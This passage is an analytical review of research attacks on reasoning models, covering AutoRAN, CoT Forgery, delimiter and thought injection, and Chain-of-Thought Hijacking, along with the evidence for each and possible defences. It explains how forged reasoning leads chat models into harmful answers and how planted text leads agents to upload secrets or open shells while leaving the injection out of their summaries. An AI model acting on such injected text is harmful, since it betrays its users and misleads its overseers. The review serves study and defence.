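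The perfect scores come from a lenient judge. The surrogate decided when an attack had succeeded, and it was instructed to give 7 or 8 to an answer that supplied a relevant method without completing the request. The GPT judge was strictest on HarmBench, where many requests are for a finished article or plan and AutoRAN tends to get an outline. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize attacks of this kind for diluting the original request and getting less harmful answers. But the GPT scores may understate what an attacker could achieve, because the GPT judge saw only answers that the surrogate had already counted as successes. An attacker with a stricter judge inside the loop could have kept trying.

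An attacker whose surrogate never refuses might not need the target. Liang and colleagues address this by scoring the surrogate's own reasoning, which averaged between 5.6 and 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.1 to 9.6 for o4-mini's answers. This suggests that using the target improves the results, but the difference is probably exaggerated because the surrogate's rough working is being compared with the target's finished answers.

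The result on Qwen3-8B provides little evidence about whether a weak model can help to break a strong one, because the surrogate is an altered copy of the same model. It does include a useful baseline, since Qwen3-8B refused every HarmBench request when the researchers asked directly. AutoRAN succeeded on all of them, compared with 74% for AutoDAN-Turbo, an older automated attack.

### What the surrogate and the trace each contribute

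To test the surrogate's contribution, the researchers removed its simulated reasoning and kept the template. On AdvBench, the success rate fell from 100% to 8% on o3, 12% on o4-mini and 24% on Gemini.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the simulated reasoning leads the target to start the task directly. However, this reasoning also supplied most of the prompt's specific content, so removing it took out content as well as style. As with H-CoT, nobody tested whether a plain list of the same steps would have worked as well.

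In a separate test, hiding the target's trace from the loop lowered the success rate only slightly. This is partly because many first attempts succeeded, before the loop had read anything from the target. Against o3, the first attempt succeeded on every AdvBench and HarmBench request. Against o4-mini, it succeeded on 76% of AdvBench requests, 62% of HarmBench requests and 78% of StrongREJECT requests.

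The revised paper also reports how often each branch of the loop was used. On o4-mini, the branch for refusals with visible reasoning accounts for 28% of the successes on HarmBench, 14% on AdvBench and 11% on StrongREJECT. If all of those attacks had failed without the trace, the success rate on HarmBench would have fallen by at most 28 percentage points. The actual drop should be smaller, because the loop restarts when there is no trace, and new attempts often succeed. The counts for Gemini are puzzling, because 26% of HarmBench successes are attributed to this branch, but in the 2025 results 49 of the 50 requests had succeeded at the first attempt.

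An appendix to the revised paper nevertheless claims that many attacks on the more robust models would fail if providers hid the traces. The researchers' own test doesn't support this. They also offer a mathematical account of the loop, in which L_safety measures how strongly the target's safety mechanism objects to a prompt x, and the reasoning behind a refusal, p, approximates the gradient of that objection:

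p ≈ ∇ L_safety(x)

The gradient is the direction in which the objection grows fastest, so the surrogate moves the prompt the other way, by a step of size α:

x_next = x − α × SemanticUpdate(x, p)

This is only an analogy. A prompt is text, so the algorithm can't subtract a gradient from it, and it computes no loss and has no step size. The analogy also assumes that the model's objection appears in the trace, but it did not appear in o4-mini's summary in the example above.

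AutoRAN is best described as an adaptive attack that reads the target's reasoning when it can. It would count as a live-trace attack only if it stopped working without that reasoning. Some of the gain from repeated attempts comes from chance, since a target that refuses once may comply the next time. To measure the value of feedback, researchers would need to compare AutoRAN's loop with the same number of fresh attempts that ignore the target's replies.

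### The cost of a feedback loop

Liang and colleagues report that a successful AutoRAN attack costs 0.9 to 1.6 cents and takes 22 to 32 seconds, including failed attempts and running the surrogate. Chen and colleagues object to the extra computation that repeated refinement requires, but at these prices it would deter almost no one.

Detection is probably a bigger problem for the attacker. On AdvBench, the 50 successes against o4-mini took about 85 queries, so about 35 failed, and one request took nine attempts. A provider that keeps logs can see a series of similar prompts from one account, many of them followed by refusals, and can restrict the account before the loop finishes. The attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts, but OpenAI may require verified accounts for summaries, and those are presumably harder to replace.

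A loop that reads reasoning also depends on an interface that the attacker doesn't control. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who appears to work for the company confirms that o3 sometimes omits a requested summary, particularly when the request includes tools. Liang and colleagues could not turn off one such tool, web search, for o3 and o4-mini. AutoRAN treats a refusal without reasoning as a firm rejection and abandons the prompt, so a missing summary could make it discard a prompt that needed only a small change.

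Access can also differ between sellers of the same model. Microsoft listed the summaries for o3 and o4-mini as available only to customers with limited-access approval. A developer reports in *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a post on Google's forum, that summaries from Gemini 3 Pro Preview suddenly stopped arriving through one type of request but still arrived through another. Changes like this can break an attacker's code and make it hard to compare success rates measured at different times.

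An attacker who wants to hijack someone else's agent would have to run the loop beforehand, on their own account with the same model, and then hide the finished text where the agent will read it. If the agent ignores that text, the attacker may never find out, and has no refusal to use in revising it.

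## Forged reasoning that the model takes for its own

H-CoT and AutoRAN put imitation reasoning into ordinary messages, but neither study shows whether the text worked because it resembled reasoning or because of what it contained. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested the two separately and found that style mattered far more than the quality of the argument. The paper attributes this to role confusion, in which a model infers who wrote a text largely from how it sounds. Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning can therefore get the trust that the model normally gives to its reasoning.

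The CoT Forgery attack puts fabricated reasoning into a user message or a web page. An attacker needs some examples of how models reason to prepare it, but can send it without access to the target model's reasoning.

### The trust a model gives to its own reasoning

A server adds markers to a prompt to give each part a role. The developer's instructions have the system role, the customer's message has the user role, and web pages and other outside data have the tool role. The model's reasoning and its visible answers each have their own role. Developers train models to give system instructions priority over user messages and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions.

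Reasoning is unusual in this ranking because a model produces it in order to act on it. The trace would be of little use if the model had to re-examine every conclusion in it. Ye and colleagues therefore expected an attacker who could pass text off as the model's reasoning to avoid the scrutiny that models apply to user messages and web pages.

Attackers can't usually assign the reasoning role themselves. In a write-up of the work from June 2026, Ye and colleagues explain that providers sanitise role markers that a user types, for example by splitting them into ordinary characters. CoT Forgery doesn't use the markers. For each harmful request Q, a second model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads the request along with a few examples of reasoning in the target's style. It then writes a forged trace C, which cites an invented policy and concludes that the policy permits the request. The attacker sends both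 together:

P = Q ⊕ C

where ⊕ joins the two texts. The attacker sends P once and doesn't revise it after a refusal.

This attack is close to the version of H-CoT that failed, in which Kuo and colleagues gave o1 an altered justification. They rewrote displayed thoughts, which were probably summaries, while Ye and colleagues imitated the style of the reasoning itself. That may explain the different outcome, but the two teams also used different models and requests.

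### Results in chat and against agents

For the chat test, Ye and colleagues sent all 313 StrongREJECT requests to six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and the nano, mini and full versions of GPT-5. Without the attack, the success rate was 0–4%. CoT Forgery raised it to more than 80% on o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and to 17–52% on the GPT-5 models. The average was about 60%.

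They also tried the unchanged attack on three models from other developers and report success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

The increase over the plain requests is large enough to be convincing. The comparison with older jailbreaks, which also scored between 0% and 4%, is weaker because Ye and colleagues took those figures from OpenAI's model documentation and didn't run the jailbreaks themselves. The model that wrote the forgeries also judged the replies. It checked only whether each reply supplied the requested information, so the results don't show how detailed or dangerous the answers were.

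In the agent test, the attacker controlled only a web page. The researchers hid instructions in copies of 100 Wikipedia pages and had an agent with command-line access summarise each page. The instructions told the agent to find a file of secrets in its workspace and upload it to an outside server. On their own, these instructions worked on 0–2% of the pages, except with gpt-oss-20b, where they worked on 26%. When the researchers added a paragraph of forged reasoning that approved the upload, the success rate rose to 56–70% on every model.

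These figures count attempts to upload the file, whether or not they succeeded. In the example Ye and colleagues publish, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted in its own reasoning that it shouldn't upload secrets, but then uploaded them.

CoT Forgery also doesn't require feedback from the agent, and lack of feedback is the usual obstacle to hijacking other people's agents. The attacker writes the page in advance, never reads the agent's reasoning or answer, and receives the file on their own server if the attack works.

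### Absurd arguments in a familiar style

To find out why the forgeries worked, Ye and colleagues first replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones. For example, the forged reasoning claimed that the policy permitted the request because the user had a lucky coin or a dog, or because it was after 10 p.m. The absurd forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. A model that evaluated the justifications as claims from a stranger should have rejected nearly all the absurd ones.

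The researchers then had the model that wrote each forgery rewrite it in normal prose, keeping the argument but removing the clipped syntax, repetition and vocabulary typical of the target's reasoning. A human reader would see little difference in meaning, but the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a large drop on all six models.

The H-CoT study had no such control. Together, the two results make it unlikely that the forgeries work by persuading the model, since a bad argument works if it is written in the right style, and even a better one mostly fails without that style.

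These results don't show that style alone is sufficient. Even the absurd forgeries stated that the model could comply, and the researchers don't report testing text that sounded like reasoning but didn't reach that conclusion. The plain versions also succeeded somewhat more often than requests with no forgery, so the argument may have a small effect of its own.

Rewriting a text can change more than its style. In forum replies to readers, one of the paper's authors, who posts as charlescye, concedes that this step "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously". A finer-grained test helps here, because it changed one feature at a time:

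| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replaced "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replaced the most characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replaced the five most characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turned fragments into standard sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Removed all of the style | 20% | 10% |

CoTness measures how strongly the model's internal state marks the text as reasoning. Replacing one common phrase lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, which is hard to explain by loss of meaning. Ye and colleagues attribute all the results in this table to gpt-oss-20b, yet they report a success rate above 80% for that model in the main test. The differences between the rows are therefore safer to rely on than the absolute figures.

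### Where the examples of reasoning came from

If style matters this much, the attacker needs to know what the target's reasoning looks like. Ye and colleagues describe CoT Forgery as a black-box attack, which is accurate for sending the forged reasoning, but that description leaves out how they obtained the examples that the second model imitated.

The researchers could read the raw traces of the gpt-oss models because anyone can run those models. For models that hide their traces, according to an appendix, they wrote prompts that caused some of the reasoning to appear in the visible answer. They also noticed that several model families reason in a similar style, so they used one set of examples for most of the models.

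CoT Forgery therefore belongs with the harvested-trace attacks, although its prompt contains an imitation of the collected reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. To write the prompt, the attacker needs a few samples of reasoning from the target or from a model that sounds like it, but they need no more samples to carry out the attack.

The shared set also suggests that hiding a model's traces gives limited protection. If gpt-oss's reasoning sounds enough like that of o4-mini and GPT-5, whose traces OpenAI hides, an attacker can skip the spillover step. Ye and colleagues don't report which examples they used for which model, and they didn't compare forgeries based on the target's own reasoning with forgeries based only on an open model's. That comparison would show how much access to hidden reasoning helps this kind of attacker.

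A few examples may have been enough because the style was so uniform. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, members of an AI security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours trying to break gpt-oss-20b. They found that whenever it resisted a jailbreak, its reasoning had much the same simple structure and often referred to its "policy". When it complied with a harmful request, it sometimes made up a new policy. Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning of OpenAI's models in late 2025 in similar terms, and suspect that deliberative alignment produced this style. If they are right, training meant to make the models safer also made their reasoning easier to imitate.

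### What the role probes measured

The ablations show that style changes the model's behavior. Ye and colleagues also wanted to show that it changes the model's internal representations. For each token t, a model computes a hidden state h_t, a long list of numbers that carries information about the token and its context. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from these numbers.

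The difficulty in building a probe for roles is that, in real conversations, text marked as reasoning also sounds like reasoning, so a probe could learn either property. The researchers avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapping every passage in the markers of each of five roles. Since the wording was identical, the probe could learn only what the markers changed. It estimates the probability of each role k as

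P(k | h_t) = exp(w_k · h_t + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h_t + b_j)

where the weights w and b come from training and the sum runs over all the roles. CoTness is this probability for the reasoning role:

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

The researchers tested the probe on a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b gave advice on growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the visible answers 5%. When the researchers removed all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85%. In this model, writing that sounds like reasoning has nearly the same internal effect as a marker that labels it as reasoning, and the style outweighs the marker when they conflict.

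Across the 313 chat attacks on gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Ye and colleagues think forgeries score higher because they contain the typical features of reasoning at a higher density. When the researchers removed the reasoning style from the forgeries, CoTness fell to 29%, and the probe classified most of the text as user input.

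Across 626 attempts, half with the style and half without it, the success rate rose with the CoTness of the forged text, from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. The probe reads only the prompt, so in principle someone could use it to predict how likely an attempt is to succeed before the model generates anything.

The rise from 9% to 90% is less informative than it looks because the researchers pooled two kinds of text that already differed greatly in both CoTness and success. The graph would slope upwards even if CoTness couldn't distinguish successful forgeries from failed ones in the same style. charlescye acknowledges that CoTness doesn't predict success effectively within a single style, and suggests that those forgeries vary too little in CoTness to show a relationship.

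A second experiment, on ordinary prompt injection, is cleaner. The researchers kept one malicious command fixed and changed only the text around it, using 212 templates, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. They measured the command's "Userness", the equivalent of CoTness for the user role, in 1,000 attacks on an agent that ran on gpt-oss-20b. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest. They also fitted a regression that takes into account which role each template claimed:

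log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if it claims to be user text) − 0.64 (if it claims to be tool output)

On this estimate, an increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, even among templates that claim the same role.

These are still correlations. The usual test of whether an internal feature causes a behaviour is to change the feature directly and see whether the behaviour changes. charlescye says that early attempts at this looked promising but weren't robust, and that the probes detect a downstream trace of role perception rather than its cause. The argument for causation instead resembles the use of instrumental variables in economics. The template changes which role the model perceives while the command stays the same, so a change in success must come from the change in perceived role.

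This assumes that a template affects success only through perceived role, but a template might also make the command stand out more from the surrounding page. charlescye replies that any such factor would also have to respond to real role markers, because the probes were built to detect those, and would therefore be part of role perception. This is reasonable, but it makes "role perception" a fairly broad term.

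The evidence on CoTness also comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues extended the work on user text to four open-weight models, where text in a user's style kept 76–88% Userness even inside tool markers. But they note that a clear internal boundary around reasoning is less common than one between user and assistant text, and that gpt-oss-20b has an especially clear one. Role confusion is thus a well-supported explanation for gpt-oss-20b, but a plausible extrapolation from the style ablation for GPT-5, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect.

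### Attacks that rely on the delimiters

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues used a more direct method. Their prompts imitate the delimiters that mark where a model's reasoning begins and ends, so the inserted text looks like a finished trace in structure as well as style. The model then tends to go straight to the answer. The attack is grey-box because the attacker must know each model's exact delimiters, which anyone can look up for an open-weight model.

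The study compared several variants of the attack on 1,883 harmful requests from five benchmarks. The fixed variant inserts the same general statement of permission every time. In the request-specific variant, a version of Qwen3-8B with its refusals removed writes a detailed plan for each request, and the attacker inserts that plan instead. The gradient-optimised variant searches for a string that makes the model skip its reasoning and begin its output with the final answer.

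| Variant | Access needed at crafting time | ASR on gpt-oss-20b | Harm score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Delimiters | 62–72% | 44–58 |
| Request-specific | Delimiters and a second model | 91–92% | 62–73 |
| Gradient-optimised | Weights and delimiters | 67–75% | 23–38 |

The ranges cover the five benchmarks. The attack success rate is an average over four automatic judges, one of which only detects refusal wording, so the harm scores are a useful check on it.

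Access to the model's weights didn't make the attack better. The gradient-optimised variant, which requires that access, got the least harmful answers. Chen and colleagues say it had a higher attack success rate than the fixed variant, but this is true on only four of the five benchmarks, and on two of those the difference is about one percentage point or less. The experiment is more interesting as evidence about the mechanism, because it shows that a model can skip its safety reasoning without a forged justification in the prompt.

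The attacker doesn't have to read the target's reasoning during the attack in any of the three variants. A different model writes the request-specific plan, so that doesn't require a trace from the target either. But the fixed justification sounds much like gpt-oss's own reasoning, some of which the researchers had presumably read.

The fixed variant transferred poorly to Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Even with its delimiters adapted to that model, it succeeded on at most 3% of the requests in any benchmark, while the request-specific variant succeeded on 53–88%. Phi-4 evidently could refuse without reasoning first, but a request-specific plan overcame this. This suggests that the content of the inserted reasoning matters more on some models than the ablations on OpenAI's models would indicate.

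The attacks also worked through hosted versions of gpt-oss, where the request-specific variant succeeded on 88–92% of requests with the 20b model and 94–97% with the 120b model. The hosts may have processed the typed delimiters as real ones, in which case the attacker was writing the model's trace through the user message, a live-trace attack by the definition used here. Alternatively, the models may have responded to text that merely resembled real delimiters, which would make the attack a forgery in user text, much like CoT Forgery. An attacker with only API access to a closed model is probably limited to this second kind of attack, because the provider sanitises the delimiters and may not have published them.

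Delimiters aren't necessary, however. On gpt-oss-20b, CoT Forgery succeeded more than 80% of the time without them, while the fixed variant succeeded 62% of the time on the same StrongREJECT requests. The studies used different judges and reasoning settings, so these figures don't establish which attack is stronger.

Imitation reasoning in a user message doesn't always work this well. When Chen and colleagues recreated H-CoT for comparison, it succeeded on only 6–20% of requests with gpt-oss-120b, and AutoRAN's prompts succeeded on 22–37%. A mismatch in style could explain this, or the recreation of H-CoT may have been weak, because the H-CoT study hadn't released code for writing new prompts.

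### Injected thoughts in the documents that agents read

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) examines the same weakness in newer open-weight models, under the name thought injection. It varies both the style and the delimiters, so it gives a better idea of how much each contributes.

The researchers first put short, generic thoughts in a user message. Three models had access to 150 fictional customer records, with instructions not to reveal personal data. The researchers sent 100 different injections ten times each, with and without delimiters. Delimiters raised the share of runs that leaked data from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the delimiters made no clear difference (10.6% with them and 11.8% without).

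About a fifth of the leaks appeared only in the model's reasoning. Illendula and colleagues count these as successes, but an attacker who has only API access and can't see the raw trace would not have received them directly.

The second experiment used an agent asked to summarise a business document. The attacker could write only the document, and wanted the agent either to open a reverse shell (a connection that gives an outsider control of its machine) or to insert a backdoor into a code repository. To prepare the injected thoughts, the researchers openly asked a model to carry out the task and recorded its reasoning. They tested each model with its own reasoning, with the other model's reasoning, and with plain instructions in the style of a user. They ran each combination 50 times, and a person checked every transcript.

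| Injected text | MiniMax-M2.5, with delimiters | MiniMax-M2.5, without | GLM-5.2, with delimiters | GLM-5.2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42% / 50% | 8% / 10% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20% / 14% | 6% / 2% | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| User-style instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The first figure in each pair is the success rate for the reverse shell, and the second is the rate for the backdoor. Unlike the figures for CoT Forgery against agents, these count only attacks that achieved their whole objective.

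The attack worked best on MiniMax-M2.5 when it combined the model's own reasoning with delimiters. Reasoning from GLM-5.2 worked less well on MiniMax, and MiniMax's reasoning hardly worked on GLM. CoT Forgery had transferred to GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 without modification, but those models were older, and getting a harmful answer in a chat is simpler than getting an agent to modify and publish code. Imitating the general style of reasoning may be enough for a chat jailbreak, while an agent attack benefits from a closer match to the target model's reasoning.

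A trace in which a model describes how it carried out a task contains the model's own plan as well as its writing style, so the closer match might be in the plan rather than the style. The model may find its own plan easier to follow. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this and propose experiments that would pair one model's style with another's plan. The plain instructions also presented the task as a security exercise with hidden secrets to find, which may have made them easier to recognise as an attack.

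To craft this attack, the attacker needs raw traces from the target and must know which model the agent runs on. Both requirements are realistic for open-weight models. The results don't show how well the attack would work if the attacker had only a closed model's reasoning summaries or traces from a similar open model, although the weak transfer between MiniMax and GLM suggests that a poor substitute would weaken it considerably.

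A user who read only the agent's summary would often not have noticed the injection. The agent nearly always reported injected text that contained plain instructions, but it often failed to report injected reasoning, even in many of the runs where the attack failed. GLM-5.2 failed to mention MiniMax's reasoning in 92% of the reverse-shell runs with delimiters, but in only 22% without them. Illendula and colleagues conclude that delimiters suppress disclosure, but in their own tests MiniMax-M2.5 failed to report GLM's reasoning slightly more often without delimiters.

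### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to strip reasoning delimiters from everything that a user or a web page supplies. Illendula and colleagues call this unreliable because some attacks work without delimiters. It still looks worth doing, since in their own agent results it reduced the success rate of the most successful attack from 42% to 8% on one task and from 50% to 10% on the other. It would have no effect on CoT Forgery, which uses no delimiters.

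They also warn that stripping delimiters can move leaks into the reasoning, where a filter on the visible answer would miss them. Judging by their percentages, this happened on one model but not on another. On Qwen3.8-27B, leaks that appeared only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 runs without the delimiters. On GLM-5.3-Flash, they fell from about 19 to 11, although their share of all leaks increased.

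For a stronger defence, Illendula and colleagues suggest a classifier that flags outside text written in the style of the deployed model's reasoning, along with checks on the agent's actions as well as its final answer. The classifier would need updating whenever the model changes, and it could flag harmless material such as published logs of AI agents. Another option, based on the style ablation, is to have a second model paraphrase untrusted text before the agent reads it, though neither team reports testing this. Paraphrasing might remove most of a forgery's effect, but it would add cost, could damage code or exact wording, and would expose the second model to the same injections.

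A developer could instead train the model to recognise forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist CoT Forgery. The success rates from the original tests are therefore out of date for those models, although the write-up gives no new figures. Later results on MiniMax-M2.5 show that open-weight models can remain vulnerable to similar attacks.

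Ye and colleagues believe that the closed models resist by distrusting their own reasoning, and consider this a safety problem in itself. A model that can't tell its own trace from an imitation has to distrust both, so it uses some of its capacity to check genuine reasoning. It may also act less consistently on its conclusions, which would make the trace a poorer explanation of its behaviour. charlescye reports that models that notice a tampered prefill also seem to resist prompt injection better, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

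The argument depends on how the models resist forged reasoning, which outsiders can't easily check. A model might learn to discount only text with signs of forgery and continue to rely on its real reasoning. Developers could test this by measuring how closely a model's answers follow its own trace before and after it is trained to resist forgeries.

Ye and colleagues would prefer models that identify roles from something an attacker can't write. Researchers have experimented with adding a separate signal for the role to each token's internal representation. The server would set this signal, so text in a message or web page couldn't change it. charlescye expects that getting models to use the signal would be the hard part, and suspects that models learn to associate style with role in their earliest training, before developers introduce the formal markers.

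## Chain-of-Thought Hijacking: a fixed prompt that needs no trace

H-CoT, AutoRAN and CoT Forgery all insert text that imitates a model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025, revised in May 2026) describes an attack with a similar name to H-CoT, but in this one the target generates all the reasoning itself. The attacker combines a harmful request with a long, harmless task, such as a Sudoku or a logic puzzle, and does not read or copy from the target's trace.

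In the researchers' tests, the attack outperformed versions of H-CoT and AutoRAN on four closed models, so an attacker may be able to exploit a model's reasoning without seeing it. The researchers propose that the attack works because a long stretch of harmless reasoning weakens the model's internal signal to refuse, an effect they call refusal dilution. Their evidence comes from open models and does not rule out other explanations.

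### How the attacker writes the prompts

A second model writes a candidate prompt for each harmful request. The attacker sends it to the target and records whether the target refused and how long its reasoning was. The second model uses this feedback to revise the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

The attacker needs feedback from the target while crafting the prompt, but black-box access is enough. The answer shows whether the target refused, and the reported token counts show roughly how long it reasoned. It is unclear how much knowing the reasoning length helps, because the refusals alone might be enough to guide the revisions.

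At attack time, the attacker sends one finished message and needs no access to the trace. The finished prompt is therefore a static template in the sense used here, although the attacker can't reuse one puzzle for different requests, because the second model builds new material around each request. The attempt that succeeds during refinement already produces the harmful answer, so the prompt is only "fixed" if the attacker keeps it and sends it again, perhaps to another model. Researchers could test how well finished prompts work without feedback by sending each one once to a model that wasn't used to refine it.

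### Success rates on closed models

The researchers used the first 100 requests in HarmBench and compared their attack with H-CoT, AutoRAN and Mousetrap, a 2025 attack that rewrites the request through a chain of steps.

| Target | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | AutoRAN | H-CoT | Mousetrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 61% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% | 60% | 44% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 5% | 11% | 22% |
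| o4-mini | 94% | 47% | 65% | 25% |

The new attack's success rates are high enough to show that it worked on these models, at least according to the automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the targets. Its margin over the other attacks is less reliable. AutoRAN's success rate on o4-mini here is about half of what Liang and colleagues reported, although their loop used a lenient judge. Any test of H-CoT on HarmBench also depends on reconstructing how H-CoT's prompts are written.

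The table also gives no query counts. An attack that keeps revising its prompt has an advantage over one that sends a prepared text once, whether or not either uses a trace. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of queries to the target.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an attacker needs to see a model's reasoning to exploit it. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the puzzle prompts succeeded on 94% of requests, while neither of the attacks that imitate reasoning succeeded on more than 11%.

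### The evidence for refusal dilution

The explanation builds on work by Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that refusal in ordinary chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's hidden states. To find this direction, researchers subtract the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports a similar direction in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model. Removing it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to harmless requests reduced compliance from 94% to 1%.

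The researchers then scaled v to length one and measured how strongly it was present in the hidden state of the last token:

R = ⟨h_last, v⟩

They call R the refusal component. According to the dilution hypothesis, tokens that express harmful intent raise R and harmless tokens lower it. A model computes each new token from a weighted mixture of earlier ones, with attention weights that add up to one. If every token had equal weight, a 50-token request would receive 5% of the attention in a 1,000-token context but about 0.1% in a 47,000-token context. Real attention is far from equal, so the researchers had to measure the effect.

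The researchers had Qwen3-14B generate about 47,000 tokens of reasoning about a puzzle, then cut text from the middle to make versions as short as 1,000 tokens. The puzzle and the request stayed the same. With harmful requests, R fell in the model's later layers as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the same trend more weakly between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

This is a good way to isolate length, but it may measure R too early. According to the published algorithm, the text ends with the puzzle reasoning, before the model starts to reason about the harmful request. A low R at that point might only mean that the model is still working on the puzzle, and the refusal signal could recover once the model turns to the request.

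The attention measurements are closer to the proposed mechanism. With H for the tokens of the harmful request, P for the puzzle tokens in the prompt and α_t for the attention weight on token t, the researchers calculated

attention ratio = Σ_(t in H) α_t / Σ_(t in P) α_t

The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, the longest version that fitted in memory, so the request lost attention relative to the puzzle. The added text alone can't explain the fall, because the request and the puzzle are both in the prompt and don't change as the reasoning grows. The decline is about 17%, which seems modest for an effect that is supposed to make a model stop refusing.

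The researchers also tested attention heads, the parallel components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. They selected 60 heads in which the ratio fell most consistently with length. When they disabled these heads, R no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In a smaller test, disabling six selected heads had a greater effect than disabling six random ones.

These heads evidently help produce the refusal signal. But disabling a head is much more drastic than reducing its attention to the request, and the experiment again measured R rather than how often the model gave a harmful answer. The evidence for a causal link from longer reasoning, through these heads, to compliance is therefore incomplete.

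All these measurements required white-box access to open models, but an attacker can carry out the attack without that access and without knowing whether the explanation is right.

### Whether longer reasoning is the cause

In a preliminary test on s1-32B, another open reasoning model, the success rate rose from 27% with almost no reasoning to 51% with the model's usual amount and 80% when a prompt encouraged more. The requests didn't include puzzles, so the extra reasoning was presumably about the harmful task itself. The result suggests that more reasoning made this model less safe, but it doesn't show that harmless reasoning dilutes a refusal.

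On another model, the original reasoning trace made refusals more robust against steering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and steered the model's hidden states away from refusal. The model complied with 39% of the requests when its original trace was kept and 70% when there was no trace. When the researchers let it generate a new trace under steering, compliance rose to 94%.

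Both the content and the length of a trace therefore seem to matter. Reasoning about why a request is harmful can support a refusal in a way that solving a Sudoku does not. This is compatible with refusal dilution, but not with a general rule that longer reasoning weakens refusals.

The start of the trace may also affect whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on the trace it generated. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the trace often determined whether the model refused, and first sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually.

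This suggests another explanation for the puzzle attack. When a prompt opens with a puzzle, the model probably starts its trace by solving it, so it may be committed to helping before it reaches the request. If so, a short puzzle might work nearly as well as a long one.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that removing the refusal direction worked less reliably in four reasoning models than in chat models, and typically reduced performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%. The nearly complete control over Qwen3-14B may therefore not be typical.

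### Whether the explanation applies to closed models

Outsiders can't measure R or attention in Gemini, Claude, Grok or OpenAI's hosted models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own method, which needs an unaltered trace as well as access to hidden states. Researchers can still change the settings an API offers and see whether the results match the theory's predictions.

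*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports a test of its attack on GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, using 50 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The researchers note that success was highest at low effort, but the highest and lowest rates differ by only four requests, so the test shows no clear effect of reasoning effort.

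This result is a problem for the explanation, because the attack should have done much worse at minimal effort if a long trace were essential. GPT-5-mini may have worked through the puzzle in its visible answer instead, which would also have put a lot of harmless text before the harmful part. In that case, dilution could still be the cause, but it wouldn't depend on a reasoning trace.

Prompt length alone seems to have little effect on the safety of most newer closed models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed plainly worded harmful requests in contexts of 64,000 tokens. Eight of the nine closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed safe on 91–100% of the requests. The ninth, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed safe on 55%.

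The same study found a much bigger weakness when the researchers split each request into fragments that the model had to combine. Splitting requests lowered the average safety rate across 15 open and closed models by 40–48 percentage points, even without a long context. Extending the context to 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 12–15 points. More reasoning effort improved refusal, the opposite of the result on s1-32B.

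Fu and colleagues' results make disguise a serious alternative explanation, but they don't refute refusal dilution, because the long text was supplied in the prompt, whereas the puzzle attack makes the model generate it. In the GPT-5 example in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the prompt restated the harmful request in the puzzle's neutral vocabulary and never named its real purpose. GPT-5's reply was also fairly mild. The model may have failed to detect the harmful purpose, rather than detecting it and then losing track of it.

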